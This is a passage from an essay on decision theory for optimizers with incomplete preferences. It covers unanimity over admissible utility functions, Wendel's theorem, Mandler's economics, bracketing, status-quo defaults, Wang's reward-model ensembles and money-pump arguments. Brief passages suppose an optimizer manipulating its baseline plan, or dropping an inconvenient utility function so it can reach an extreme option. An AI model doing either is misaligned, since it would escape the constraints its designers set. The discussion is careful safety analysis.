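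Negative Dominance would exclude that lottery, but it is easy to get around if the designer merely adds it as a further test. A lottery with a 0.1% chance of C, and the remaining probability divided between R and B as before, passes because one of its prizes is better than Q.

The two versions of the rule differ less when the optimizer makes many small, independent choices. If the practice assigns each of 9,000 patients to A or B by lottery, about 3,000 will get A and 6,000 will get B. If the overall scores are averages over patients, they will be very close to 7.33 and 7. When there is only a single irreversible decision, no possible outcome has the expected scores.

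The choice also depends on what the functions represent. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) considers two people and two unranked kinds of life, a and b. In one lottery, a coin flip decides who gets a and who gets b. In the other, both people get a slightly improved version of a on heads, and both get b on tails. Every outcome of one lottery is unranked against every outcome of the other, so by Negative Dominance neither lottery is better. Yet the second lottery gives each person the same chances as the first, with a better version of a. If the admissible functions stand for different people, this is a strong reason to judge by expected scores. The reason is much weaker if u1 and u2 are two precise definitions of "good access", because definitions, unlike people, have no interests that a better chance could serve.

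Tarsney and colleagues present the conflict as an argument against incomplete values, but they think people who accept incompleteness would most naturally give up Negative Dominance. They suggest replacing it with a weaker principle, that one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible completion of the ranking, some prize of the first is better than some prize of the second. The lottery between A and B passes this test against Q. A is better than Q when the weight on u1 is above 3/19, and B is better than Q when it is below 2/3, so at least one prize is better at every weight. The weaker principle is natural for someone who thinks "better" is vague, since it is then definite that one of the prizes is better than Q but not which one, and less natural for someone who, like Raz, thinks the values themselves have gaps.

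The weaker principle doesn't constrain an optimizer that already requires a higher expected score on every function, because a lottery can't have a higher expected score than Q unless one of its prizes does. A designer who wants to limit gambling needs a separate rule, such as a cap on the chance of finishing below the baseline on any function. A 2% cap would allow the receptionist despite the 1% risk and exclude all the lotteries above that mix B with A or R. But it would still allow a lottery with a 99% chance of C and a 1% chance of R, which has expected scores of 6.95 and 4.45, because the cap doesn't limit how far a score may fall.

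## How often such improvements exist as the set grows

Each function added to the admissible set can rule out more options, so requiring unanimity may leave only the baseline. Whether that happens depends on how closely the functions are related and on how many things the optimizer can change.

### When a small change can raise every score

Suppose the practice can gradually adjust the share of appointments it keeps for same-day callers and the number of receptionist hours. Each utility function then has a gradient, which lists the rate at which its score changes as each quantity increases. If a function has gradient g and the practice makes a small change v, the score changes by about g·v, the sum of each rate times the change in its quantity.

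Paul Gordan proved in 1873 that a change v with g·v > 0 for every gradient g exists exactly when zero lies outside the convex hull of the gradients, the set of all their weighted averages. If some weighted average of the gradients is zero, the same weighted average of the gains g·v is zero for any v, so the gains can't all be positive. If zero is outside the hull, let v be the point of the hull nearest to zero. Then g·v is at least v·v for every gradient g, because otherwise a step from v towards g would come closer to zero. Since v·v is positive, a small enough step in the direction v raises every score.

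For example, let the gradients of u1 and u2 be (2, 1) and (−2, 1), where the first component is for the same-day share and the second is for receptionist hours. Raising the share increases u1 and lowers u2, but adding hours increases both. Now add a third function that falls as staff costs rise, with gradient (0, −1). Weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 average the three gradients to zero, so no small change raises all three scores. If the third function also increased with the same-day share and had gradient (3, −1), raising the share by 1 small unit and the hours by 2.5 would raise the scores by 4.5, 0.5 and 0.5 units. Drawn as arrows from the origin, the three gradients would then all lie on one side of some line through the origin, which is impossible when the third gradient is (0, −1).

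Gordan's condition covers only small changes. When it fails, a larger change may still raise every score, unless the functions are all concave (have diminishing returns throughout). If they are, the weighted average that is flat at the current option is also highest there, so no change of any size can raise every score.

### Functions with nothing in common

Random gradients provide a benchmark. Wendel (1962), in *A Problem in Geometric Probability*, found the chance that random points on a sphere all lie in one hemisphere. As Wikipedia's *Wendel's theorem* notes, this is also the chance that zero lies outside their convex hull. For k functions and d adjustable quantities, the chance that some small change improves every function is

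P(k, d) = 2^−(k−1) × [C(k−1, 0) + C(k−1, 1) + … + C(k−1, d−1)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing i things from n. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, show how little the result assumes. Reversing any of the gradients must leave their joint distribution unchanged, and they must not line up in special ways, such as three lying in one plane when there are three or more quantities.

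The proof works by counting regions in the d-dimensional space of possible changes. For each function, a flat boundary through zero separates the changes that raise it from those that lower it. The k boundaries cut the space into regions, and each region corresponds to one pattern of functions raised and lowered. There are 2^k conceivable patterns, but only 2 × [C(k−1, 0) + … + C(k−1, d−1)] regions. Since reversing a gradient swaps the changes that raise that function with those that lower it, every pattern is equally likely to be the one in which all the functions rise. The chance that some region matches that pattern is therefore the number of regions divided by 2^k. With two quantities and three functions, three lines cut the plane into six sectors, so the chance is 6/8.

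P(k, d) is also the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in k − 1 tosses of a fair coin. An improvement is therefore certain when there are no more functions than quantities, and has a chance of one half when there are twice as many. For ten quantities:

| Number of functions | Chance that some small change improves all | Chance that one random small change improves all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 in 1,024 |
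| 20 | 0.5 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 30 | about 0.03 | about 1 in 1 billion |
| 40 | about 0.0005 | about 1 in 1 trillion |

The last column is 2^−k, because each function has an even chance of favouring a random change. With ten functions an improvement always exists, but finding one by trying random changes would take about a thousand attempts. With 20 functions, Cover and Efron's results imply that when improving directions exist, they make up on average 1/524,288 of all directions. An optimizer that knows the gradients can calculate one of these directions, but a committee that votes on whatever its members propose may never see one.

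Having more quantities to adjust makes an improvement more likely to exist and the threshold sharper. With 1,000 quantities, the chance is still one half at 2,000 functions but about 1 in 100,000 at 2,200. The number of policies that no other policy dominates also tends to grow as the set grows.

### Agreement in familiar and unfamiliar cases

Wendel's calculation is too pessimistic for most admissible sets, because it assumes that each function is as likely to fall as to rise under a change, whatever the others do. Admissible functions are all ways of making the same values precise, so they tend to agree. For example, any reasonable version of "good access" rises when the telephone is answered sooner. Suppose that along one direction of change each function's gain is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 functions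 gain is then about 40%, instead of 0.05%, and other directions might succeed if this one fails. Counting functions can also exaggerate the problem, because a blend of functions already in the set gains whenever they all gain, so adding it rules out no further improvements.

The agreement between admissible functions may not extend to unfamiliar options. If the designer builds the set by removing functions that contradict people's judgments, the remaining functions agree mainly about the kinds of change that people have judged. They can still disagree about other kinds, so their gradients along those directions may be closer to Wendel's random ones. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, make a similar argument about beliefs. Someone who knows she is overlooking possibilities has no principled way to choose a probability for all of them together, so they think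 she should use a wide set of probabilities. A change with obvious benefits can then lose unanimous support because of one unfamiliar side effect.

Vetoes of this kind can prevent extremal Goodhart failures, in which a proxy stops tracking the goal outside the familiar range, but they also block good options that are new. Some methods seek the same protection by penalizing unfamiliar states.

### An economy where almost every optimum has optimal neighbours

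Welfare economists met this problem when judging policies for people whose choices are inconsistent. *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics* (Mandler, 2008) considers people whose preferences depend on the circumstances of the choice, or "frame", such as what they already own. One popular approach counts a change as making a person better off only if it is no worse for them by their preferences in every frame. Each person then has something like an admissible set, and a policy has to pass this test for everyone.

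Suppose Ann and Ben share ten litres of wine and can pay each other in money. Each values a little more wine at £10 a litre, minus £1 for every litre they already hold. With these complete preferences, only an equal split is Pareto optimal, because at any other split one of them values extra wine more than the other and they can trade. Now suppose each person's valuation varies by up to £1 either way between frames. A trade is a unanimous improvement only if the buyer's lowest valuation exceeds the seller's highest. If Ann has 4.5 litres, her valuation runs from £4.50 to £6.50 and Ben's from £3.50 to £5.50, so no price makes a trade better for both of them in every frame. Every split that gives Ann between 4 and 6 litres is now optimal. If the valuations varied by up to £5 either way, every split would be optimal.

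Mandler's theorem generalizes the example. He assumes that if a person would accept any of several bundles in place of her own, she would also accept any mixture of them. He also assumes that people always want more of something and that their preferences vary smoothly. The crucial assumption is that each person's frames leave a range of acceptable exchange rates among all the goods, whatever bundle she has. In typical economies of this kind, all Pareto optima are surrounded by other optima, except for a set with zero volume. For I people and L goods, the set of optima has L(I − 1) dimensions, as many as the set of all allocations. If preferences were complete and otherwise standard, it would have only I − 1. With 1,000 people and 100 goods, the set of optima has 99,900 dimensions under Mandler's assumptions and 999 under complete preferences.

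The proof uses the fact that, at a typical optimum, some set of prices lies strictly inside everyone's acceptable range. If the allocation shifts slightly, the ranges also shift slightly. The same prices still lie inside them, so the new allocation is also optimal.

As a result, unanimity cannot justify a response to a small problem. If each litre Ann drinks does Ben 50p of harm, the best split under the complete preferences gives her 4.75 litres instead of 5. With the £1 variation, the optimal range becomes 3.75 to 5.75 litres, so an equal split is still optimal and the rule gives no reason to change it. Mandler points out that policymakers face a similar difficulty when preferences are complete but unknown, because they must then avoid harming anyone under any preferences that person might have.

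The theorem doesn't show that improvements are rare everywhere. For example, if Ann has 2 litres, she and Ben can still make a trade that satisfies every frame. An optimizer following the unanimity rule can correct large mistakes of this kind, but it stops at the edge of the optimal region, which is wider when the functions disagree more.

### Keeping disagreement to a few features

The set of optima has fewer dimensions if the disagreement concerns only some goods. Mandler calculates that, under further technical conditions, each disputed good adds one dimension for each person undecided about it, not counting the first. If all 1,000 people are undecided about the same three goods out of 100, the set has 999 + 3 × 999 = 3,996 dimensions, far short of 99,900. A designer can therefore limit the set of optima by letting the admissible functions differ only about the features whose value is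 really in dispute. The designer must then settle everything else, and if the values have gaps there too, the optimizer will act on rankings that the designer invented.

Judging each group of goods separately can also keep some disagreements out of the decision. In *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, Mandler (2016) lets a planner judge who gains most from having more of each group, without saying how much one group matters relative to another. If the benefit from each group is independent of the others and diminishes as people get more, there is exactly one best allocation. A practice with fixed numbers of same-day slots and named-doctor appointments could give each kind to the patients who benefit most from it, without ranking speed against continuity. But this would not tell the practice how many of each to offer, and it requires comparing patients' gains, which the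 unanimity rule avoids. Mandler acknowledges that the planner's best allocation may not be Pareto optimal, although this conflict disappears when individual preferences are incomplete enough.

### Allowing a few dissenters

Improvements are much more common when only nearly all the functions have to favour them. In Wendel's random case with ten quantities and 40 functions, the boundaries cut the possible changes into about 586 million regions. The average number of regions that all 40 functions favour is 0.0005, but it rises to about 54 when 36 functions are enough.

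Dropping the unanimity requirement also drops its guarantee that no function ranks the result below the start. Repeated steps with 99% support can even lead to an option that every function ranks below the start, as the cycle-like example from Hájek and Rabinowicz showed. Comparing each new option with the original baseline prevents this, because an option that every function ranks below the baseline has no support against it. But the scores of outvoted functions can still fall without limit. Suppose only one function in 20 counts patients who can't use a telephone. A 95% rule would let the practice shut those patients out, even though one function in the set registered the harm. The outvoted function may be the only one without an error that the others share.

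### Setting aside the unsettled consequences

Kollin and colleagues propose a rule called bracketing for people who are clueless, meaning they can't say which of two acts has better total consequences. The rule represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions and first applies the unanimity test to the acts' expected values. If the test gives no answer, bracketing sets aside the affected people for whom the comparison is unsettled and decides by the acts' effects on everyone else.

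Their example, adapted from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, concerns a donor who can protect one child from malaria, worth 10 to that child, or grant another child's wish, worth 1. Future people lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. Let the chance of running out be 30% if the donor grants the wish, and anywhere from 20% to 80% if she prevents malaria, because saving lives affects population growth. The wish has a total expected value of 6, and preventing malaria has one between −60 and 30, so neither is better. Setting aside future people leaves 10 against 1, and the donor should prevent malaria. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 30%, which spoils the example. Future people then do at least as well from the wish on every distribution, so the rule can't set them aside and gives no verdict.)

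The simplest version of the rule, which removes unsettled people one at a time, can choose an option that is certain to be worse. Suppose option X gives one person 1 and option Y gives her nothing. A second person gets 10 under X and 0 under Y, and a third gets 0 under X and 20 under Y, or these two people's places are swapped. The donor doesn't know which. Either way, the total is 11 under X and 20 under Y. But the comparison is unsettled for the second and third person individually, so the rule drops both and chooses X. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version that uses the largest groups whose total is settled. Here that group is all three people, so the rule chooses Y. Both versions can still rank three options in a cycle, because different comparisons set aside different people.

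The larger groups can also disagree. Clifton (2025), in an overview also titled *Bracketing cluelessness*, considers a campaign to reduce meat-eating, which would spare farmed animals but might increase suffering among wild ones. When such groups conflict, bracketing gives no more guidance than unanimity. Clifton also doubts that there is a good way to divide consequences into the units that the rule sets aside, since neither persons nor regions of space and time work well. A designer who applied bracketing to features of an outcome would similarly have to choose how to divide the outcome into features. One reader of the overview objected that someone who sets a subject aside may never learn about it. Kollin and colleagues concede that their rule may not always recommend gathering information when it should.

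A more basic objection is that bracketing treats a gap in the ranking as a tie. A small benefit to someone else should break a tie but, as with law and music, need not settle a choice between unranked options. Hedden made this point against a related principle. Kollin and colleagues reply that the objection assumes one view of how reasons combine, and that on their view an unsettled consequence gives no reason either way.

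Even if that reply works for a donor, bracketing is a poor safeguard against Goodhart failures. In the malaria example, the verdict would be the same if future people lost 100 million instead of 100 when resources ran out, because the comparison for them would still be unsettled. Their losses can affect the decision only when the same act is better for them, or for a group that includes them, under every distribution. An optimizer that followed the rule would often be using a proxy that included only the consequences it could already compare, and searching harder could lead it to options whose other consequences were disastrous.

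## Choosing a default when no option dominates

Suppose the practice can't afford another receptionist and its partners refuse to decide by lottery. Option C and all the lotteries then drop out. E, the clumsier version of A, is still ruled out because it is worse than A on both functions. The present system (Q) scores 4 and 4, same-day appointments (A) score 20 and 1, and named doctors (B) score 1 and 10, so none of the three dominates another. But the practice will have some booking system next month whatever the partners do.

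Sen's *Reason and Justice* separates optimal options, which are at least as good as every other, from maximal ones, which no other option beats. Q, A and B are all maximal and none is optimal. Sen applied the distinction to Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Both haystacks are maximal and starving is not, so the ass could eat either one without ranking them. The practice has a harder choice because doing nothing is also maximal. It needs a default, an action to take when its rule selects no single option.

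### Keeping the status quo

The most cautious default is to keep what is already in place. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) builds a theory of choice on this idea. Its decision-maker has a set of probability distributions instead of a set of utility functions, and she prefers one gamble to another if the first has a higher expected value under every distribution. Under Bewley's inertia assumption, she also stays with her status quo unless she prefers an alternative. He uses this to explain why people who disagree about the future rarely bet on it, since each would need odds that look favourable under every probability she takes seriously. If utility functions replace the distributions, inertia is essentially the unanimity rule, and the practice keeps Q.

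Bewley considers inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it, and he grants that moving to an unranked alternative would be equally rational. His case for inertia is mostly practical. Nobody can plan a whole life in advance, and a person who changes her plans only for a clear improvement has fewer changes to make and fewer new options to consider.

People favour the status quo. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) cites a 1989 experiment by Knetsch in which almost half the participants chose the first good when offered a choice between two. When participants were given that good at the start and could exchange it for the other, about 90% kept it. The paper models such a person as having several criteria. Without a status quo, she chooses the option with the highest total score. With one, she first discards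 every option that scores below the status quo on any criterion, then chooses the highest total from the rest. This simplifies the assumptions behind an earlier model in *Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005).

The procedure can settle choices that unanimity leaves open. Filling cancelled slots (14 and 4) and writing each patient's usual doctor on her file (4 and 9) both improved on Q, but each scored higher than the other on one function. Their totals are 18 and 13, so the practice would fill cancelled slots. Adding the scores requires a common scale, but a mistake in that scale can't take the practice below Q on either function, because the procedure compares the options with Q before adding their scores.

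When only A and B are on offer, the practice stays at Q. If Q were not the status quo, the practice would choose A, which has the highest total (21, compared with 11 for B and 8 for Q). If it already had B, it would keep B. The result therefore depends on which option counts as the status quo.

### Which status quo?

Bewley defines the status quo in three ways, each in terms of a plan. If a new option comes as a complete surprise, the status quo is whatever the person intended to do before it appeared. If she foresees that new options may appear, she plans to use one only when using it beats leaving it alone on every distribution. Bewley proves that an undominated plan of this kind exists if the options are suitably independent, and notes that one may not exist otherwise. In his loosest version, she plans only roughly and abandons a plan only when she has to in order to gain. Bossert and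 Suzumura (2007) mention that the status quo could also be the option she selected at the previous stage, if it is still available, or the goods she starts with.

A plan is a poor baseline if the person who made it overlooked a relevant possibility. In Bewley's example, a woman borrows against next year's income, which will be 3 or 5. She puts the chance of the lower income between 1/6 and 1/3. Borrowing 2 is a reasonable plan if she doesn't consider that someone may offer her insurance. An insurer then offers her 2 units if her income is low in exchange for 1 if it is high. She refuses because buying would be a loss if the chance of a low income is 1/6. If she had allowed for the offer from the start, she could have borrowed slightly more and planned to buy a little insurance, which would have been better at every probability in her range, however unlikely the offer was.

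In the booking example, suppose that the supplier will switch off the present software at the end of the year, and that both scores will fall to 0 if nobody acts. The partners could pay to keep the software running, which would preserve Q. What they expect, however, is that the manager will install E. The unanimity rule then gives a different answer for each baseline:

| Baseline | u1 | u2 | Undominated options the rule permits |
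|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction: the software stops | 0 | 0 | Q, A or B |
| Current state: Q | 4 | 4 | Q |
| Expected course of events: E | 19 | 0 | A |

A partner who wants same-day appointments can exploit this. The rule would not let her move the practice from Q to A. But if she first gets E into the plan, A becomes a unanimous improvement on what everyone expects, and she never has to argue that speed matters more than continuity. An optimizer that also drew up the plans could do the same.

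There can be good reasons to trust a default that someone else has set. Gilboa and Fan Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, consider an employee who doesn't know how much to pay into her pension. If she assumes that a benevolent administration made the most common choice the default, she may do well to accept it, although such imitation can also lead a whole group into a bad decision. The assumption is less safe when whoever sets the default stands to gain from it, and the economist Dean notes that governments and firms have begun to exploit the power of defaults.

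Inaction can also be the worst option. Wang discusses donated livers, where sharing organs over a wider area helps the sickest patients but lengthens transport and raises the risk of damage. Suppose a system can't rank a very sick patient far away against a less sick patient nearby. If it waits until it can, the liver spoils and neither patient gets it. With the spoiled liver as the baseline, giving the organ to either patient is a unanimous improvement, so the unanimity rule would permit either choice. A system that halts whenever it can't find a single best option is dangerous in cases like this, where several options are better than halting.

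### Picking and secondary criteria

The partners could take A or B without a reason for preferring it. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this picking. They said a person chooses when her preferences between the options determine which one she takes, a definition Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*. She picks when her preferences don't determine it, as with two identical tins of soup. *The Concept of Picking* says the picker falls back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons, and argues that picking is just as desirable as choosing in the right circumstances. Picking is quick, and it never selects an option that the values rule out.

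A shopper loses nothing whichever tin she picks, but the practice loses 19 points on u1 if it picks B over A, and 9 on u2 if it picks A over B. Wang thinks it is fine to pick between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but that a coin toss would be unfitting for Sartre's student, who had to choose between his mother and the Free French. A machine also needs a way to pick. Using a random number amounts to running the lottery that the partners refused, and taking the first option on the list leaves the decision to whoever writes the list.

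Picking gives little protection against Goodhart failures. R, the drop-in clinic that keeps no records, scores 200 on u1 and −50 on u2, and it is maximal because every other option scores far lower on u1. Suppose a longer search finds 97 maximal options like R, each offering more speed and less continuity. With Q, A and B, that makes 100 maximal options, so a random pick will select an extreme one 97% of the time.

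Levi would instead apply a secondary criterion to the options that pass his main test, E-admissibility. He discusses security, for example, which favours the option with the best worst result. Security doesn't settle the booking example, because A and B both have a lowest score of 1. Q has a lowest score of 4, but it is already excluded because it is not E-admissible. The partners would need another criterion, such as cost or how easily they could reverse the change.

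A secondary criterion can't override a ranking the values support, but its influence grows with the number of unranked options. If cost is the criterion and only A and B remain, cost decides between two systems the partners have already examined. If a thousand options remain, the optimizer searches for the cheapest, and cost becomes the only objective for most practical purposes. That option might well be R, since a clinic without records needs fewer staff. If the partners care about cost, the admissible functions should already include it.

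### Committing to an option or asking a person

Chang thinks that people can do better than pick when two options are on a par. The reasons supplied by the world don't settle the choice, but a person can create a new reason by committing herself to one option. The partners might decide to be a practice where patients know their doctor, and discard every weight on u1 above 0.3. B is then better than A and Q at every remaining weight. Unlike a pick, this commitment would also guide later decisions, such as whether to recruit part-time doctors. Ullmann-Margalit used the word "opting" for decisions that are likely to change a person's beliefs and values so much that she becomes a different person.

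The partners could equally have committed to speed, so the commitment can't show that B was the better choice beforehand. It also removes some protection against scoring errors. Suppose B's score of 10 on u2 should have been 2. With the full set, the unanimity rule would have kept the practice at Q, because B scores lower than Q on u1. Having committed, the partners move to B, which is actually worse than Q on both functions.

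Chang recommends instead that a machine facing a hard choice stop and wait for a person. This leaves the decision with the people whose values are at stake, but the machine still needs a default for what happens while it waits. The person may not have a ranking either. If she picks an option anyway and the machine records her choice as a preference, it has learned something false about her. The machine must also decide what to ask. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so selecting the few worth asking about already requires some theory of what people value. Algorithms that choose questions avoid this difficulty only because a designer has already specified the candidate utility functions.

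When a decision leaves no time to consult people, they can be asked in advance. In the liver research that Wang describes, Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation rules on historical American data. They recorded each rule's total deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distances, identified the rules that others dominated, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers adopt a rule, it ranks the candidates as soon as a liver arrives. The rule is again a single complete ranking, but the policymakers chose it after seeing the alternatives and can defend its trade-offs.

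### Can an optimizer recognize a hard choice?

All these defaults require the optimizer to recognize when it needs one. Wang objects to current AI agents because neither a weighted sum nor the Pareto test distinguishes unranked options from tied ones. In his fruit example, one basket holds 3 apples and 4 oranges, and the other 1 apple and 7 oranges. Both pass the Pareto test whether the shopper is indifferent between them or finds them incommensurable, and no later step recovers the difference. Wang also rejects policy entropy, which measures how evenly a system spreads probability over its possible actions, because it can be high when the options are tied, when they are unranked, or when the system is uncertain.

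Language models can describe a choice as hard, but Wang denies that this counts as identifying a hard choice. He thinks they play the role of a decision-maker by predicting text and don't weigh objectives of their own. This matters less for the practice than he suggests, because software that reliably flagged A and B as unranked would be useful to the partners however it worked. Wang accepts that a model could in theory learn to predict which choices people find hard, but the training data makes him doubt whether this is feasible.

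He describes three ways in which the failure to identify hard choices harms alignment:

- Blockage: experts could agree with certainty that several ways of weighing efficiency against fairness are permissible and that none is uniquely correct. A system that needs one exact set of weights can't reproduce their agreement.
- Untrustworthiness: if Sartre's student had found his decision easy, we would think that something was wrong with him. We may feel the same about a machine that never finds a choice hard.
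- Unreliability: someone who goes to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it, or come to prefer it after deliberating. Her choice looks the same in all three cases, so a system that learns from it can't tell what she values.

Blockage is the most serious of these, since it would remain even if everyone agreed and all the data were perfect. The argument from trust is weaker. Wang notes that people have long let ordinary software make decisions without expecting it to recognize hard choices, though he adds that AI systems have wider tasks and less supervision. The unreliability problem can be partly solved. Wang doubts that ordinary respondents can distinguish incommensurable options from tied ones, but they don't need to understand incommensurability. A researcher can apply the small-improvement test by asking whether £10 off the Lisbon trip would settle the choice, although a traveller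 who was merely uncertain might give the same answer.

Wang's own remedy adapts Hájek and Rabinowicz's idea of several permissible orderings. An agent would contain several reward models, each weighting the objectives slightly differently. If all the models score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If they all score the options equally, it is indifferent, and if their rankings conflict, it classes the choice as hard. A small improvement to one option will often leave the rankings in conflict, as in the small-improvement argument. The models form an admissible set with a unanimity rule, and Wang presents the proposal as conceptual and untested.

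The ensemble deals with part of his objection, since it will rank preventing the Holocaust above having a piece of cake if every model gives human lives enough weight. It does worse with ties. In the fruit example, let each model put weight w on apples and 1 − w on oranges. The baskets score 4 − w and 7 − 6w, which are equal only when w is 0.6. Models with weights of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65 will therefore rank the baskets differently, and the ensemble will class the choice as hard even if the shopper is perfectly indifferent. Wang says the models will agree on equality when the options are "completely identical", but his own baskets are not identical. The designer could fix the exchange rate between apples and oranges in every model and vary only the disputed weights. But she would then need to know already where the shopper has an exact exchange rate, which is what she was supposed to learn from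 the ensemble.

Uncertainty raises a similar problem. Reward models learned from data may conflict because the data are thin, not because the options are incommensurable. That was Wang's complaint about policy entropy. In reply to a related worry, he contrasts his proposal with robust optimization, which assumes that one set of weights is correct but unknown and usually considers a continuous range of them. His ensemble contains separate sets of weights, none of them uniquely correct. This difference affects whether more data would help, but not which pairs the agent ranks, because adding averages of the sets doesn't change the partial order. The agent can treat disagreement as incommensurability only if the designer has first established that each model is a permissible way to weigh the objectives.

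### Picking without resolving

Wang argues that even an AI agent that could identify hard choices could not resolve them. Resolving a choice, in his sense, means moving from having no preference to having one through deliberation in which the agent changes. Tossing a coin, returning to a weighted sum or switching off the ensemble would select an option without resolving the choice. People can reconsider their ends and reorder their priorities. Wang holds that no known technology lets an AI agent do the same, because systems that modify their own rewards do so under procedures that people designed for human purposes. He relies on expert opinion for this point and does not claim to prove it.

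Whether a machine can resolve such a choice depends largely on how strictly one defines resolving it. An ensemble that discarded some of its models after examining arguments would go from having no preference to having one. Wang would deny that it had resolved the choice as a person does, because humans designed the procedure. People also revise their values using abilities they did not design, but he answers that they are not usually serving a higher authority's purposes. That difference concerns autonomy and doesn't show that the machine would deliberate any worse.

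He also leaves open whether anyone should build agents that can resolve hard choices. Such agents might come to pursue goals that people don't share, and their changing objectives would be harder to interpret. Perhaps people should also make some trade-offs themselves, even if machines could. But a machine may face decisions where it has no time to ask and an arbitrary pick seems wrong. Wang also argues that randomizing breaks the link between an agent's internal states and its actions, so an AI that was accountable for a hard choice would have to resolve it. He admits that most philosophers doubt that AI systems can be accountable at all. Randomizing also doesn't seem to remove accountability, since a surgeon who tossed a coin to allocate a liver would still have to answer for it.

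There is a stronger reason for caution if the set is meant to prevent Goodhart failures. An agent that resolves a hard choice by narrowing its admissible set loses the protection of every function it discards, as the partners did when they committed to named doctors. The partners had no target score to reach, but an optimizer that could choose which functions to discard might get the highest score by dropping u2, and nothing would then keep it from R.

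## Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited over a sequence of choices

An optimizer might also narrow its admissible set because gaps in its ranking can leave it worse off after several choices in a row. Each swap in a series can be permissible on its own, yet the series can end at an option that every admissible function ranks below the starting point. Philosophers call such a series a money pump because a trader could keep the difference as profit. They have long used money pumps to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

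### The pump and its premises

Suppose the practice already offers only same-day appointments (A), and a software supplier proposes two swaps:

1. The practice can exchange A, which scores 20 and 1, for named doctors (B), which scores 1 and 10. The two are unranked, so maximality permits the exchange.
2. It can then exchange B for E, the clumsier version of A, which scores 19 and 0. B and E are also unranked, so maximality permits this exchange too.

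The practice ends with E, which is a point worse than A on both functions. Gustafsson calls this the single-souring money pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), because the last option is a slightly worse, or "soured", version of the first. In the related single-sweetening pump, the practice starts with E and declines B, which it would have had to accept to be offered A later.

Neither pump forces the practice to lose anything, because it may also refuse the second swap in the first pump and accept both swaps in the second. Gustafsson grants that pumps of this kind are implausible as ways to exploit people. A supplier who tried the first one might only end up trading B for A. But he thinks the souring pump still shows that the practice should refuse the first swap, provided it knows which offers are coming. His argument has four main premises:

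- It is irrational to end up knowingly with a worse version of something one could have kept for free.
- If a sequence of choices is irrational although the person's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
- What it is rational to choose at any step depends only on the options still open. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person will in fact choose later.

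If the practice accepts both swaps, the sequence is irrational by the first premise, so one of the swaps is irrational by the second. By separability, it can't be the second swap, because A is no longer available and B and E are unranked, so it must be the first. By the fourth premise, the first swap is irrational even if the practice would have stopped at B. Gustafsson needs this result for his full argument that rational preferences are complete.

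Separability is the easiest premise to reject. Gustafsson defends it by comparing the lost option A to a sunk cost, which should not affect later decisions. But people who honour sunk costs usually end up with something worse, whereas a practice that refuses E because it once had A is left with B, which is not worse than E by its own values.

### Vetoes and contracts

The unanimity rule blocks the souring pump, because it never lets the practice leave A for B. But it fails in the sweetening pump, where the practice vetoes B and so never reaches A. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, defended a similar policy in *Why Subagents?*, which describes an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. He later changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* he and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences could do better by its own values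 if it filled them in.

In their example, two people, John and David, have to share a pizza. They start with cheese, are offered a randomly chosen topping three times, and trade only when both prefer the new pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. Both could gain from a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability, with the two probabilities set so that the overall chance of anchovy stays the same. The contract then only shifts some probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer.

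Wentworth and Lorell don't work out the probabilities. If each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings other than cheese, the contract works when John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability 2/3:

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Chance with vetoes | Chance with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4/64 | 1/64 |
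| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37/64 | 37/64 |

Each man's expected utility rises from about 3.23 to 3.28. The contract also makes the pair behave as if they were maximizing a single utility function. If David's utility gets a weight of 2/3 and John's gets 1/3, pepperoni and anchovy tie, both beat mushroom, and no policy for answering the offers has a higher expected weighted sum than the contract.

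Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. It requires John and David to agree about how likely each offer is. It also assumes that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This is odd for people but could describe an AI system whose preferences a designer or a training process had fixed in advance. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that if the argument holds, incomplete preferences are an unreliable basis for safety.

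The contract also removes the vetoes' protection. John sometimes ends up with anchovy when his veto would have left him with mushroom, and he accepts this only because the contract raises his expected utility. A medical practice that gave up u2's veto on similar grounds would be relying on its predicted scores. If the score of 200 for R, the drop-in clinic that keeps no records, was a mistake, nothing would stop the practice from moving to R.

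### Remembering what was turned down

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who had proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down, replied to Wentworth and Lorell that their argument covers only one short-sighted veto rule. Under his alternative, an agent compares whole sequences of trades, rejects any sequence if another available one is a unanimous improvement on it, and picks arbitrarily from the rest. Such an agent never settles for an option that is worse than one it turned down earlier or could still reach.

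This rule avoids both pumps without ranking A against B. A practice that starts with A may move to B but must then refuse E. A practice that starts with E must accept B, because that leads to A, and may then take A or keep B.

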